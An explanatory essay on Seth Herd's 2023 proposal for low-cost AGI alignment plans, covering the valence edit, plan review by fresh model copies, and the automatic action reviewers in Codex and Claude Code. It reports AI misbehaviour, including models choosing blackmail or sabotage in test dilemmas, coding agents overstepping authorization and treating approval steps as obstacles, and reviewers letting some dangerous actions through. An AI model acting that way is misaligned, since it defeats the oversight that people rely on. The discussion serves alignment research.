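# Seth Herd's "We have promising alignment plans with low taxes"

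## What the post argues and the terms it uses

*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* is a short essay by Seth Herd on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that people can safely live alongside. Herd posted it on November 10, 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum where researchers and amateurs discuss the risks of advanced AI. He had turned to alignment roughly a year earlier, after about two decades in cognitive psychology and neuroscience working with neural network models of how the brain produces complex thought. He argues that two little-noticed plans for aligning advanced AI add so little burden that developers might adopt them voluntarily.

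Herd's plans are for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people. Each plan fits only one AI design, and nobody knows which design will reach AGI first.

One candidate is a reinforcement learning agent, which tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. Many of these agents have an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. The actor learns from the critic's estimates, so a game-playing program can start to favor a strong position long before it has won anything. Herd therefore treats the critic as the part that sets the agent's goals. He uses "steering subsystem" as a general term for the part of any agent that sets its goals.

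The other candidate is a language model agent. A language model on its own just continues text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program that calls the model repeatedly to make a plan, take a step with a tool, evaluate the result and choose the next step, often using stored memories. The goal is written as text, which the program keeps including in the model's input.

For brain-like reinforcement learning agents, Herd adopts Steve Byrnes's proposal to get the agent to think about something good, such as human flourishing, and then set the critic to assign that thought a high value. Herd's own proposal for language model agents is to state the goal in plain language and review the agent's plans before it acts. He keeps a third plan, John Wentworth's "retarget the search", as a fallback in case a goal-seeking process emerges by itself inside a trained network.

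### The alignment tax

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the forum's wiki, defines the tax as whatever more it costs to build an AI system that is aligned than to build one that isn't. Money is only part of it. Developers' time counts, and so do extra computing and any ability the system loses along the way. As a fraction:

alignment tax = (cost of aligned system − cost of baseline) ÷ cost of baseline

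The baseline is the system the same developer would have built without caring about alignment. For example, if the baseline cost $200 million to build and run and the aligned version cost $210 million, the tax would be 10 ÷ 200, or 5%.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, suggested measuring lost ability by how much more computing the aligned model needs, when it runs, to match the unaligned model's score. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (Leike also gives a tax of 40% for producing four answers on a tenth of all tasks. By the same counting it should be 30%, since the baseline already includes one of the four.) Leike calls this a performance tax and distinguishes it from development taxes, such as researchers' time and payment for human feedback, and from the delay before a company can release the model.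 For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on people's ratings to follow instructions, Leike roughly guessed that the development tax was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on.

The idea of an "alignment tax" appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, from February 2017, which compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computers. One is careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success, and the other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and among its best-known pessimists, expected the careful project to take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less. The earliest use of the phrase that Wiktionary's *alignment tax* records is from a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. EA Forum's *alignment tax* summarizes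 Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax, which are to get people to accept it, through persuasion or coordination, or to reduce it through technical work. Herd's post takes only the technical approach.

Yudkowsky and Herd partly disagree when they call the tax "at least 50%" and "low", but they are also estimating it for different things. Yudkowsky's comparisons are with rockets and with space probes that nobody can repair after launch. The extra work he thinks likely includes building a second AI to inspect the first, which is close to the review step in Herd's plan. Herd's estimate is for what he calls an initial loose alignment. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) lets the tax vary with how capable the technology is, so both estimates can go on one chart. A plan could then have a very low tax for a system near human level and a high one for a system far above it.

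The tax might also be negative. LessWrong's wiki entry treats "no tax" as the best case, which *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputes. Leike had already reported something like a negative tax. People testing OpenAI's models preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because the larger model wasn't trying to help them.

In machine learning, "alignment tax" now often has a narrower meaning that is easier to measure. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, and *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only the drop in reasoning ability. Herd's "low taxes" must have the broader meaning, because neither of these definitions would count the extra work required by Herd's plan for language model agents. Writing down a goal and reviewing plans doesn't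 change the network, so the measured tax would be zero however much computing the reviews used.

### The argument for voluntary adoption

Herd doesn't number his steps, but they come to this:

1. Coordination between AI developers, to slow down or to pay for costly safety measures, is difficult and perhaps impossible.
2. Developers will mostly adopt safety measures voluntarily if the measures are cheap enough.
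3. The two plans fit the kinds of AGI that are likely to come first.
4. They add little design work and little computing.
5. So developers may well adopt them, and survival may not depend on coordination.

Herd's argument depends heavily on step 2, but he spends little time on it. Leike's account of competition supports it best. Customers can easily switch from one language model to another, so a company might lose many of them over even a 10% performance tax. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), on shaping a model's values through its early training data, also assumes that developers are more likely to use a technique that is simple to implement and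 reduces capability only slightly.

All of this supports the claim that high alignment taxes deter developers, but it doesn't establish that low taxes lead them to adopt a measure. Someone at the company still has to believe the measure helps and find time to implement it properly, and Herd lists sloppy implementation among the things that could go wrong.

Herd calls the taxes low in two senses. First, the plans apply to designs that developers are already pursuing, so nobody has to change course and make a separate effort to build some safer kind of AI. Second, the plans are easy to design and take few extra resources to run, compared with a system built for capability alone. If AGI arrives by some other design, the plans would still be easy to carry out in the systems Herd had in mind, but the tax would be enormous because developers would have to abandon the leading design to use them.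 The first sense therefore depends on step 3, which is a forecast about technology. For step 4, the post gives no estimate in hours, dollars or computing for either plan.

The five steps concern whether developers would adopt the plans and don't show that the plans would work. A developer in a hurry may choose a low-tax plan whether or not it is sound. If a plan has a hidden flaw, a low tax makes it in one way more dangerous, since more people will end up relying on it. Herd recognizes this risk and thinks there is a good chance that developers will use one of these plans, because each is the obvious thing to try for its kind of AI. He gives that as a reason to analyze the plans before anyone uses them.

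### Using what the system already knows

The plans have low taxes mostly because they all act directly on the steering subsystem and use the system's own understanding to define the goal. Developers don't have to define "human flourishing" mathematically or reward a million examples of it. The system has already learned some concept of flourishing, so developers have to find that concept and make it the goal.

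This works only if the developer can pause training at what Herd calls a "para-human" level, when the system understands a fair amount about people, language and the world but can't yet escape its makers' control. If training pauses too early, the system has no usable concept of flourishing to select, and if it pauses too late, the system may not let anyone select the concept. Herd thinks developers can pause at the right time because deep networks improve fairly predictably as they train, at least until they start directing their own learning or improving themselves. Two months after the post, he wrote that he wouldn't trust the language models of the day to understand "human flourishing" in every context, but he thought they adequately understood an instruction to make sure that a particular team could shut them down for adjustments. So how long the developer has to do this depends on how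 demanding a goal the developer picks. The pause also delays release, which is one of Leike's three taxes, and Herd doesn't count it.

On January 15, 2024, Herd published a sequel that named the whole family of plans "goals selected from learned knowledge". He contrasted this approach with alignment by reward, in which developers reward good behavior and hope this creates the right goal inside the system. In Herd's approach, the system first learns about the world by whatever method works best, and the developer then selects a goal from the concepts it has formed. He expected those concepts to be richer than any that reward could build, because a system that learns by predicting its data gets a detailed correction after each prediction, whereas a reward is a single number.

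Herd illustrates the plans by imagining someone trying to explain kindness to an alien. Without a shared language, the person could show it many scenes of people helping each other. The alien might get the idea, or it might learn something close but wrong, such as charity mixed with slight contempt. This represents alignment by reward. If the person could read the alien's mind, they could wait until it was thinking of kindness and signal "that!", which represents the plans that look inside a network. If the alien knew some English, the person could use the word "kindness" and explain it until the meaning was clear, which represents the plan that states goals in words.

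A reader of the sequel asked whether this is so different from how parents bring up children. Johnny knows that hitting is bad because his mother told him so, and he cares only because he is attached to his mother. Herd answered that parents can merely suggest a goal, since they have no way to set how much the child values it. In his plans the developer sets that value directly. (The answer fits a network with a critic to edit much better than it fits a language model agent, which gets its goal as text and might treat the text as a suggestion too.)

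Another commenter challenged the distinction itself. Chatbot makers commonly tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward. One hypothesis is that this tuning teaches the model little that is new and mainly selects among behaviors it has already learned. If so, the commenter wrote, reward training also selects goals from learned knowledge. Herd agreed, and thought this would be true even if the hypothesis were false. But he thought the goals selected by reward would be poorly specified and possibly dangerous, such as doing what people like in the contexts they happened to rate. He wondered whether "explicit goal selection" would have been a better name.

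That concession reduces a difference in kind to a difference in how openly the developer chooses the goal. This openness still matters, because a developer can read, question and change a goal that someone has stated or located, but not one implied by thousands of ratings. But the limits of Herd's category become hard to justify. He excluded constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles, because the principles reach the model through reinforcement learning. If reward can also select goals, then constitutional AI looks like explicit selection carried out through reward.

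### How sure Herd was, and how readers took it

Herd calls the plans "promising" in the weak sense that he hasn't yet found a compelling argument that they would fail. He says he could find no commentary arguing against them, but also that both were new and hardly anyone had looked at them. The lack of objections is therefore weak evidence for the plans, and Herd says he published the post partly to attract scrutiny. He is sure the plans have advantages over others but unsure that they are adequate. He says in a footnote that they are plans in the way that "we'll build a bridge of steel beams" is a plan. He leaves open whether the initial alignment would survive once a system keeps learning and changing itself.

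Herd put the chance of doom, meaning that advanced AI ends in catastrophe for humanity, at around 50% even if the plans were as good as he thought. He lists other things that could go wrong, including choosing the wrong goal and conflict between the owners of several AGIs. On his LessWrong profile, he writes that he would stop all AGI development if it were up to him, but works on alignment because he can't see how to get all of humanity to stop.

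Herd also worried that publishing a promising but untested plan would give people an excuse to call for developing AI at full speed, and that if the plan then failed, the optimism would have helped cause the disaster. He published anyway because he wanted to be honest with the community he was trying to cooperate with, and because plans that needed little coordination seemed worth the risk.

The reaction was small and friendly. A stored copy of Herd's profile shows 40 points and nine comments for the post, several of them his own replies, and nobody in the thread argued that either plan would fail. One reader found it refreshing to hear about plans that somebody thought might work. Another proposed using loosely aligned systems of about human level to automate alignment research, and called this the best two-step plan available. Herd replied that if we can already align language model agents,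 and those agents are the route to AGI, there is little point in using them to align some other type of AI. The reader's proposal does affect how large a tax is acceptable, though. Leike reckons that an AI that does alignment research has no customers to lose, so it could still be worth running with a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times.

Commenters came closest to correcting Herd about Gemini, the model that Google DeepMind was about to release. One had heard that it would combine a language model with reinforcement learning. Herd doubted this until the commenter quoted the company's head, Demis Hassabis, on joining language models with "AlphaGo-type systems" (AlphaGo is the program that beat the world's best Go players). Herd then agreed that the words firmly implied reinforcement learning. Someone else pointed out that they might refer only to AlphaGo's method of searching several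 moves ahead, and Herd agreed that this was plausible. Nobody in the thread asked which of the two plans would apply to a system that was both kinds of agent.

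## Setting an agent's goals by editing its network

Herd took his plan for brain-like agents from Steven Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). Byrnes, a physicist by training, is a research fellow at the Astera Institute who studies brain algorithms and AI safety. His plan is for a future AI that learns much as a brain does over a lifetime. He thinks this would be a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent builds a model of the world, uses it to imagine possible actions and their results, and has a critic that evaluates what it imagines.

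Byrnes meant it when he called his plan "mediocre". He had no strong reason to expect it to succeed or to fail. He counted a future much better than the present as success, and he had no plan for reaching the best possible one. Still, it was roughly what he would try if someone published a working design for dangerous brain-like AGI the next day.

### Making a fan of human flourishing

The plan starts from an analogy with a person who comes to love the moon because the person they most admire says it's wonderful. They look at it more often, might collect moon-themed trading cards, and would be appalled by a supervillain's plan to blow it up. In Byrnes's account of the brain, the cortex (more or less) produces thoughts and the basal ganglia give each thought a valence, a positive or negative value. Changing the valence of the concept "moon" changes the valence of every thought that includes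 it, so nobody has to teach the moon-lover separately to like the trading cards.

A thoughtful moon-lover would notice that it makes little sense to call the moon good or bad, but Byrnes doesn't think this would stop them from loving it. If you keep asking why you should do something, you eventually reach a thing that just seems good to you, and for a moon-lover that could be the moon.

For an AGI, the developers would do the following:

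1. Train the agent for capability until it has learned the concept of human flourishing, which it needs anyway to understand people who use the phrase.
2. Find the matching neural activity, for instance by letting the agent watch videos and recording which neurons fire when somebody says the words.
3. Check the match with interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network do. When else do these neurons fire, and what do they connect to?
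4. Edit the critic so that this activity gets a very high valence.
5. Let the valence of everything else fade, while the agent learns which actions serve the new goal.
6. Let the agent carry on.

Herd once described the same procedure applied to a person. Somebody asks you to think about doing whatever they tell you. While you sleep, they recreate the brain state you were in and strengthen the connections from the active neurons to your dopamine system. You wake up loving the idea of obeying them.

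Byrnes uses flourishing only as an example and leaves the choice of goal open. But the method needs a single concept that the agent can recognize in concrete situations. He rejected "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer, because he couldn't say whether any particular future was an example of it.

### Why the agent would charge its battery

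An agent that values only flourishing might seem useless, since it wouldn't care whether its battery ran down. Byrnes answers with a simple model in which a thought's valence is a weighted average of the valences of its parts. The weights depend on how the agent is thinking about it, including which parts it attends to:

valence of thought = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where the weights add up to 1

Suppose the developers set the valence of flourishing to 100 and of everything else to 0 (these numbers are invented). The thought of recharging, by itself, then has a valence of 0. But the agent can also think of recharging as a way to keep helping people flourish. If flourishing makes up 30% of that thought, its valence is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30, and the agent plugs itself in.

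Unlike an all-knowing agent, a real one can't work out how every routine act connects to flourishing before doing it, so Byrnes expects useful acts to need some valence of their own. He thinks the brain has an algorithm that provides it. If keeping a to-do list helps you get something you value, you start to like keeping the list after a couple of repetitions. If recharging ends up with a valence of 60 by the same process, the agent recharges without thinking about people at all.

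This creates a rival to the original goal, because nothing in the agent's code separates ends from means. Byrnes concedes that an agent reflecting on the meaning of life might choose the means. He hopes that a means always gets less valence than the end it serves, as in this example, where 60 is less than 100.

But the agent chooses between whole thoughts, so that ordering isn't enough. Suppose it considers opening a new kind of clinic. Flourishing makes up 40% of the thought, and the rest is unfamiliar detail with a valence of 0, so the clinic scores 40 and loses to sitting on the charger, which scores 60. The clinic would win only if flourishing took up more than 60% of the thought. The details would also gain valence once the agent had run the clinic for a while, but it might never start. Byrnes says he needs only that the agent's good feelings about flourishing aren't crushed entirely.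 Even so, how much those feelings help would depend on where the agent's attention goes, which the edit doesn't set.

The simple average also gets destruction wrong. The thought of ending human flourishing includes the concept of flourishing, so it would get a positive score. Byrnes says in a footnote that such a thought has two steps, with the valued thing first present and then absent, and he thinks the drop makes the valence negative. In the example, going from 100 to 0 would count as −100. He connects this to temporal difference learning, in which a critic learns from changes in its own predictions, but he is somewhat unsure about the details. The plan depends on those details, because without them the agent might welcome the end of flourishing.

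### Finding the right concept in time

Neurons that fire when a person in a video says "human flourishing" might represent flourishing, or just a person saying those words. Byrnes acknowledges this problem and relies on the interpretability check to catch it. He adds that the agent must understand that the world is real and videos aren't, which might require some training in a robot body. He worries that this training could make the developer less competitive, which would be an alignment tax.

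Some goals are harder to locate in the network than flourishing. Byrnes considered the goal "I am being helpful and open to correction" and ran into what he calls the first-person problem. Videos show other people being helpful, but the developers need the network activity that goes with the agent's own sincere helpfulness. Without excellent interpretability, they'd have to record that activity while the agent was being sincerely helpful, and an agent that was only pretending would look the same.

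The edit also has to happen during the pause that Herd's plans rely on, and Byrnes can only hope the pause lasts long enough. He suggests keeping the agent in a sealed environment and perhaps having it learn at first only by predicting what it observes. An agent that started hiding its thoughts early would also defeat the interpretability check.

### Valuing what you can't perceive

Byrnes says the agent wouldn't just make itself believe that everyone is flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its present values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't tape a white paper circle to the ceiling and brainwash themselves into thinking it was the moon, because the paper is worthless by their present values.

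A commenter answered that people do this all the time, because you can't value what you can't perceive. If you can't tell a real smile from a forced one, in practice your concern for people's happiness is a concern for upturned lips. People who say they value peace and harmony often just avoid conflict, which makes the conflict harder to solve. The commenter added that people resist having such mistakes corrected, because they judge the correction by their current values. If you tell somebody that their paper circle isn't the moon, you're asking them to give up something they can easily guard for a rock far out of reach, which by those values is a bad deal.

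Byrnes replied by separating three failures, all of which he agreed could happen under his plan: developers might attach the valence to the wrong concept, the agent might act on short-term desires and undermine its long-term ones, or it might want the right thing but be mistaken about how to get it. But he disagreed that people with shallow desires are wrong about what they want. When a child overeats sweets and feels sick, the brain's reward system changes what the child wants rather than revealing a truer desire that was there all along.

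That may be right about children, but it makes the commenter's worry more serious for the AGI. Byrnes deliberately gives the agent no equivalent of the stomach ache. After one edit, nothing outside the agent keeps correcting its desires, so its concept of flourishing has to be good enough when the edit is made. He did have a reason to focus on the agent's desires at that point, because if it wiped out humanity, any regret it felt afterwards would come too late.

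### Four roadblocks

Herd met broader objections in the comments on another post, which argued that training powerful AI leads to catastrophe by default. One commenter granted that choosing goals from learned concepts is much better than training on behavior, but named two major roadblocks. Developers would need extraordinarily good interpretability to read the system's concepts, and they would have to specify the goal well enough to survive adversarial optimization. A capable agent searches for whatever fits its goal best, and the best fit may only resemble what people meant. Byrnes has imagined an agent that replaces real people with an endless game of *The Sims*, because the game matches its idea of flourishing better than anything it could achieve with humans.

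The reply listed two other problems that the approach does little to solve. The system's concepts change over time, so a goal defined in terms of them can change too. Some part of the agent might also pursue a different goal from the rest.

Herd largely agreed, but thought developers might succeed without solving these problems, and would need to solve them only to be certain of success. He suggested that a simpler goal would require less precise interpretability. He also hoped that some concepts are stable because any good learner would arrive at them, and that a self-aware agent might help keep its own parts aligned.

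The obvious simpler goals, such as following instructions or accepting correction, may be easier to define than flourishing, but they are about the agent's own conduct, so the first-person problem makes them harder to find in the network.

### Byrnes's later verdict

By December 2025 Herd and Byrnes were coworkers, and Byrnes had grown more pessimistic about the plan Herd had promoted. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), a review of his year's work, Byrnes wrote that plans of this type have "severe issues" that might not be solvable. He disliked how the plan clashes with continuous learning, distribution shifts (situations unlike those the agent learned from) and concept extrapolation (deciding what an old concept covers in a new situation). It also unnerved him that the agent's motives would be unlike those of any agent that has ever existed.

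The first three concerns are connected. As an agent learns and invents things, it meets cases that its concepts never had to cover, such as whether it is helpful to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A person can think it over and keep consulting their own moral feelings, but the edited agent has a set of associations, only some of which fit the case, and nobody knows how it would choose between them.

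Byrnes thinks people underrate this problem because "human flourishing" is nearly a synonym for "good". When you ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, you bring all your moral judgment to the question, so the concept seems to cover even unfamiliar cases. The agent would have the concept without that judgment. Readers objected that Anthropic's Claude models already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral questions. Byrnes agreed that current language models are basically fine, but he attributed this mostly to their learning by imitating people, which he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to do. If he's right, the objection supports Herd's plan for language model agents more than it supports this one.

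Byrnes had no better plan. The alternative he has worked on most is to give an AGI a reward function modeled on human social instincts, but he thought this had severe issues too. He still calls the valence edit the least bad plan of its kind. He is mildly skeptical that it would turn out all right, but goes back and forth.

Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) warns people who expect interpretability to solve the problem. Understanding one entry in an agent's model of the world might take careful study, and there would be millions of entries. Some might be impossible to describe, like the unspoken habits of a charismatic salesperson. Since the agent would keep learning, its developers would have to keep pausing it to look again, while a more careless firm let its own agent run at full speed. Herd's claim of a low tax is easiest to believe if one edit is enough.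 If developers have to repeat the search, the check and the edit for as long as the agent learns, each round adds to the tax.

### Whether profit would lead firms to do it

Herd's case for voluntary adoption depends on developers taking up a safety measure if it requires little extra effort. Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this, because it describes a method that requires even less. A firm wires its agent's reward function to a physical button and presses the button a few times, until the agent craves presses like a drug. The firm can then offer presses in return for work.

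In Byrnes's example, the owner gives the agent $100,000 and promises to press the button if the owner can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. The owner waits a year after the withdrawal before pressing it, so that lawyers and accountants can check whether the agent broke the law. The agent doesn't care about its owner's interests, but the owner gets the money as long as the agent can't seize the button or manipulate anyone. Byrnes thinks firms could automate the economy this way and make trillions of dollars, until an agent becomes capable enough to take over.

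In his December 2025 review, he is therefore skeptical that profit-maximizing companies will ever face immediate economic pressure to do the most important kind of alignment research. A firm also couldn't easily get that research by using the button. Anyone can check a bank balance, but experts already disagree about which alignment plans are sound. The agent would be rewarded for a plan that convinced them, whether or not it worked.

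This weakens Herd's argument even if his plans' taxes are as low as he says. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that any developer of brain-like AGI would immediately think of the valence edit, but developers can still leave an obvious idea unused while the cruder method is making money. However, some of the cost may not be extra. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every frontier lab now has a team working out what its own AI is doing. A lab that already pays for such a team would have less to add for Byrnes's plan.

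### Retargeting the search

Byrnes expects an AGI's beliefs and desires to be in separate parts, because programmers would build them separately. John Wentworth, who proposed "retarget the search" in 2022, expects one large trained network that contains both. His plan assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the network, which can look for ways to reach any goal it is given, as a route planner can take any destination. It also assumes that the network has a usable concept of what people want. According to *The pointer resolution problem*, developers would find the concept and the search process, then rewire the process to aim at the concept.

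Wentworth supports retargeting by arguing that sufficiently good interpretability would make more complicated alignment schemes unnecessary. A critic in the discussion of his post preferred the complicated schemes because they don't depend on the network containing a search process that can be retargeted, and because they can use weaker interpretability. In a debate between two AI systems, for instance, one could point out that the other's neurons for making pathogens were active, and a judge could act on that without understanding the rest of the network. Retargeting needs both the concept and the search process. *The pointer resolution problem* adds that the network's concepts for the things we care about might exist but be very fuzzy.

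Herd ranked the plan third mainly because he expects developers to deliberately turn language models into agents before a dangerous goal-seeking process emerges by itself inside one. Wentworth's plan also requires searching the network for the part to edit, whereas programmers of a brain-like AGI would know where its critic was because they had put it there.

### Steering by internal concepts

No one can try the valence edit on a brain-like AGI, because none exists. The nearest experiments change the internal activity of language models. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern inside Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. Claude normally says it has no physical form when asked, but the altered model said it was the bridge. It also brought up the bridge in reply to almost any question.

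This shows that developers can find a concept in a network and change the network's behavior by acting on it, which is encouraging for the early steps of Byrnes's plan. But a reader of Herd's 2024 sequel estimated that such steering methods are usually about 70% accurate on behavior outside the cases they were developed on. Herd agreed that nobody could yet set an agent's goals this way safely, but thought developers could make several attempts on a contained system below human level.

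Progress since then has been uneven. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of interpretability, attempts to use maps of a network's concepts for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, generally did no better than simpler methods. Researchers gave up on finding a single technique that would do everything, though the field has started to feel exciting again. Lie detection should be an easier test than Byrnes's, since experimenters can arrange to know which statements are false but have no comparable set of correct answers for human flourishing.

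Herd thinks even perfect steering wouldn't set a goal. A language model has no separate steering subsystem that represents goals and judges actions by them. Amplifying a concept makes the model think about it more, whereas Byrnes's edit would make an agent want it. Claude talked about the bridge constantly and took itself to be the bridge, but an agent edited to love the moon would also make plans to protect it. One reader thought this kind of steering might be enough, and that labs would prefer it to elaborate agents because it's simpler and cheaper. Herd thought agents would be the cheaper route to AGI, because they fill gaps in a language model's abilities without brute force.

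## Stating goals in plain language and reviewing the agent's plans

Herd's own plan avoids the hardest part of Byrnes's, which is finding a concept inside a network. A language model agent already takes its goal as text, so the developer can write goals about ethics and safety next to the practical one. Herd credits this idea to a 2021 book by David Shapiro. He doesn't have a complete list of goals, but thinks the most important is that the agent should accept correction.

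An agent can have good goals in its instructions and still make a bad plan. Herd therefore proposed, also in 2023, that the program running the agent should put its plans through an independent review before it acts:

1. The program gives the plan and the goals to a fresh copy of the language model, and asks how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be.
2. It asks other fresh copies how likely each of those outcomes is, and averages their answers.
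3. It has the agent revise the plan or make a new one, with the possible failures listed in the prompt.
4. If an outcome is bad enough and likely enough to cross a set threshold, it asks a person.

Suppose someone tells an agent to reduce a company's storage bill, and it plans to delete the old backups. After a long search for savings, the agent may count this as a success. A fresh copy of the agent that sees only the plan and has to name its worst side effect is more likely to point out that the company might need those backups. Herd compares this copy to a newcomer checking a committee's work. He later wrote that planners usually say yes when asked whether they really want to do something, since that's why they planned it.

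Herd didn't think review was reliable enough by itself for an agent running unsupervised. He wanted to combine it with training the model to behave well, prompting it to play a benevolent character, and having people read transcripts of its reasoning with help from other AI systems, which Tamera Lanham had proposed in 2022. He noticed that one measure could weaken the case for another, because developers have less reason to keep reviewing a model's plans if it is well trained and rarely proposes anything harmful.

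Herd expected a low alignment tax because reviewing an agent's plans for harm also catches ordinary mistakes. Anyone who wants an agent to finish its work will want to check whether its plans make sense, and can check for harm at the same time.

### What five reviewers add

Suppose each reviewer misses a bad plan 20% of the time, and one objection is enough to stop it. If five reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that they all miss it is:

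0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032%

If the five reviewers share the same blind spots, they miss the same plans, and nearly 20% of bad plans get through. Even if only half of each reviewer's misses come from shared blind spots, about 10% of bad plans get past all five, and adding more reviewers of the same kind won't change that. Fresh copies of one model have separate conversations but the same training, which is a reason to follow Herd's suggestion of mixing different models.

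Stopping a plan whenever one reviewer objects also creates false alarms. If five independent reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of good plans, together they will stop about 23% of them. Herd's averaging reduces this problem, but the others can outweigh the one reviewer who is right. If one reviewer puts the chance of disaster at 90% and the other four each put it at 5%, the average is only 22%.

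If a task takes 1,000 calls to the model, reviewing every call five times would add 5,000 more, a tax of 500%. Reviewing only 20 important decisions five times each would add 100 calls, or 10%. The tax is lower still if the developer would have made 60 of those calls anyway to catch ordinary mistakes, because the baseline is then 1,060 calls and safety adds only 40, just under 4%. But something has to decide which decisions are important, and if it misses one, that plan gets no review.

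### Hostile characters and misleading reasoning

Herd named two weaknesses of language models that could undermine his plan. One is the Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. A model playing a good character may switch to playing a bad one who was only pretending to be good, because its training text includes many such villains. Stories seldom reveal that a villain was secretly a hero, so the switch tends to go one way. Herd considered this worse than ordinary errors because more capable models wouldn't necessarily switch less often.

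His remedy is to keep conversations short and start new copies often, so that a hostile character in one copy would have to get its plan past several others. This should work if such characters are rare and emerge over a long conversation, but less well if the situation itself brings them out. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found signs that the situation can do this, in a study of why older Claude models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In one test it misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehavior, so developers can address the problem through training as well as review.

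The other weakness is that a model's written reasoning may not be how it reached its answer. Researchers have altered intermediate steps in a model's reasoning and still got the same final answer. Herd suggested giving each copy a smaller piece of the problem. By early 2025 he was also arguing that a separate reviewer could be useful even when the reasoning was unfaithful, though he still thought faithful reasoning was the best way to improve humanity's odds. He warned that intensive reinforcement learning on written reasoning might move nearly all the useful thinking into the network's hidden states, so that the text would reflect little of it.

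### Agents trained to get results

Herd's optimism in 2023 depended partly on how he expected developers to build these agents. He argued that nothing would directly push the network toward deception if developers didn't train the agent further with reinforcement learning. He acknowledged one indirect pressure, since developers would avoid a review that used too much computing or vetoed too many plans.

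A reader asked whether the reviewer's verdict would also serve as a training signal. Herd said it would only determine whether the agent acted. He hoped that agents would learn by writing notes to themselves, because reinforcement learning would bring back the danger of optimizing a goal that nobody had defined carefully. The reader shared this hope but was pessimistic, because anyone who wanted a more capable agent would obviously train it with reinforcement learning.

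The disagreement about Gemini in the comments on Herd's November post matters for the same reason. Herd's premise could still hold if Hassabis meant only that Gemini would search ahead as AlphaGo does, but not if he meant reinforcement learning.

The pessimistic reader was right about the direction of the field. Developers now train frontier models heavily with reinforcement learning, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that as labs scale it up, older safety training may no longer carry over. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that optimizing OpenAI's coding agent to complete tasks puts it under pressure to treat an approval step as just another obstacle. Herd's premise therefore doesn't describe the agents people use today.

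A weaker version could still hold. Developers can keep the reviewer's verdicts out of training, so that they never directly reward a model for getting its plans approved. Reinforcement learning also doesn't have to make a model deceptive. Kutasov's team considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail and concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. The improvements the team made before reinforcement learning also persisted through it. But the reinforcement learning in those tests rewarded harmless behavior, and the team doesn't claim its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

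### What OpenAI and Anthropic built

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer automatic review in their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. Herd calls these features a minimal version of his proposal. They replace a human check that wasn't working well. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests they see.

Codex works freely inside a sandbox, an area with limited access to files and the network, and a separate agent reviews its requests to go outside. Trębacz and colleagues report a sample of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so people had to step in about 200 times less often than under manual approval. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of synthetic test cases of overeagerness,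 where the agent does more than the user authorized.

Anthropic's reviewer also skips routine actions, such as reading files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick filter, followed by slower reasoning about whatever the filter flags. The slower stage reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary traffic. It also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, in a small test of 52 real overeager actions. Anthropic made the review less annoying and accepted that it would catch less, which is the indirect pressure Herd had predicted.

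Neither reviewer depends on the agent's reasoning being faithful. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because it performed worse when they were included. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and tool results but not its hidden reasoning.

Reviewing actions seems to require little extra computation. If a review took as much computation as an average action, reviewing 720 actions in 10,000 would add about 7%. Anthropic says its own reviews add a small number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) per action. It stopped charging most subscribers for these tokens in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default. It also reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although keen users may be more likely both to adopt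 auto mode and to submit more code.

Whether this is a negative tax depends on the baseline. Automatic review saves labor compared with asking a person every time, but adds a little overhead compared with letting the agent run unchecked. The second baseline is realistic, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

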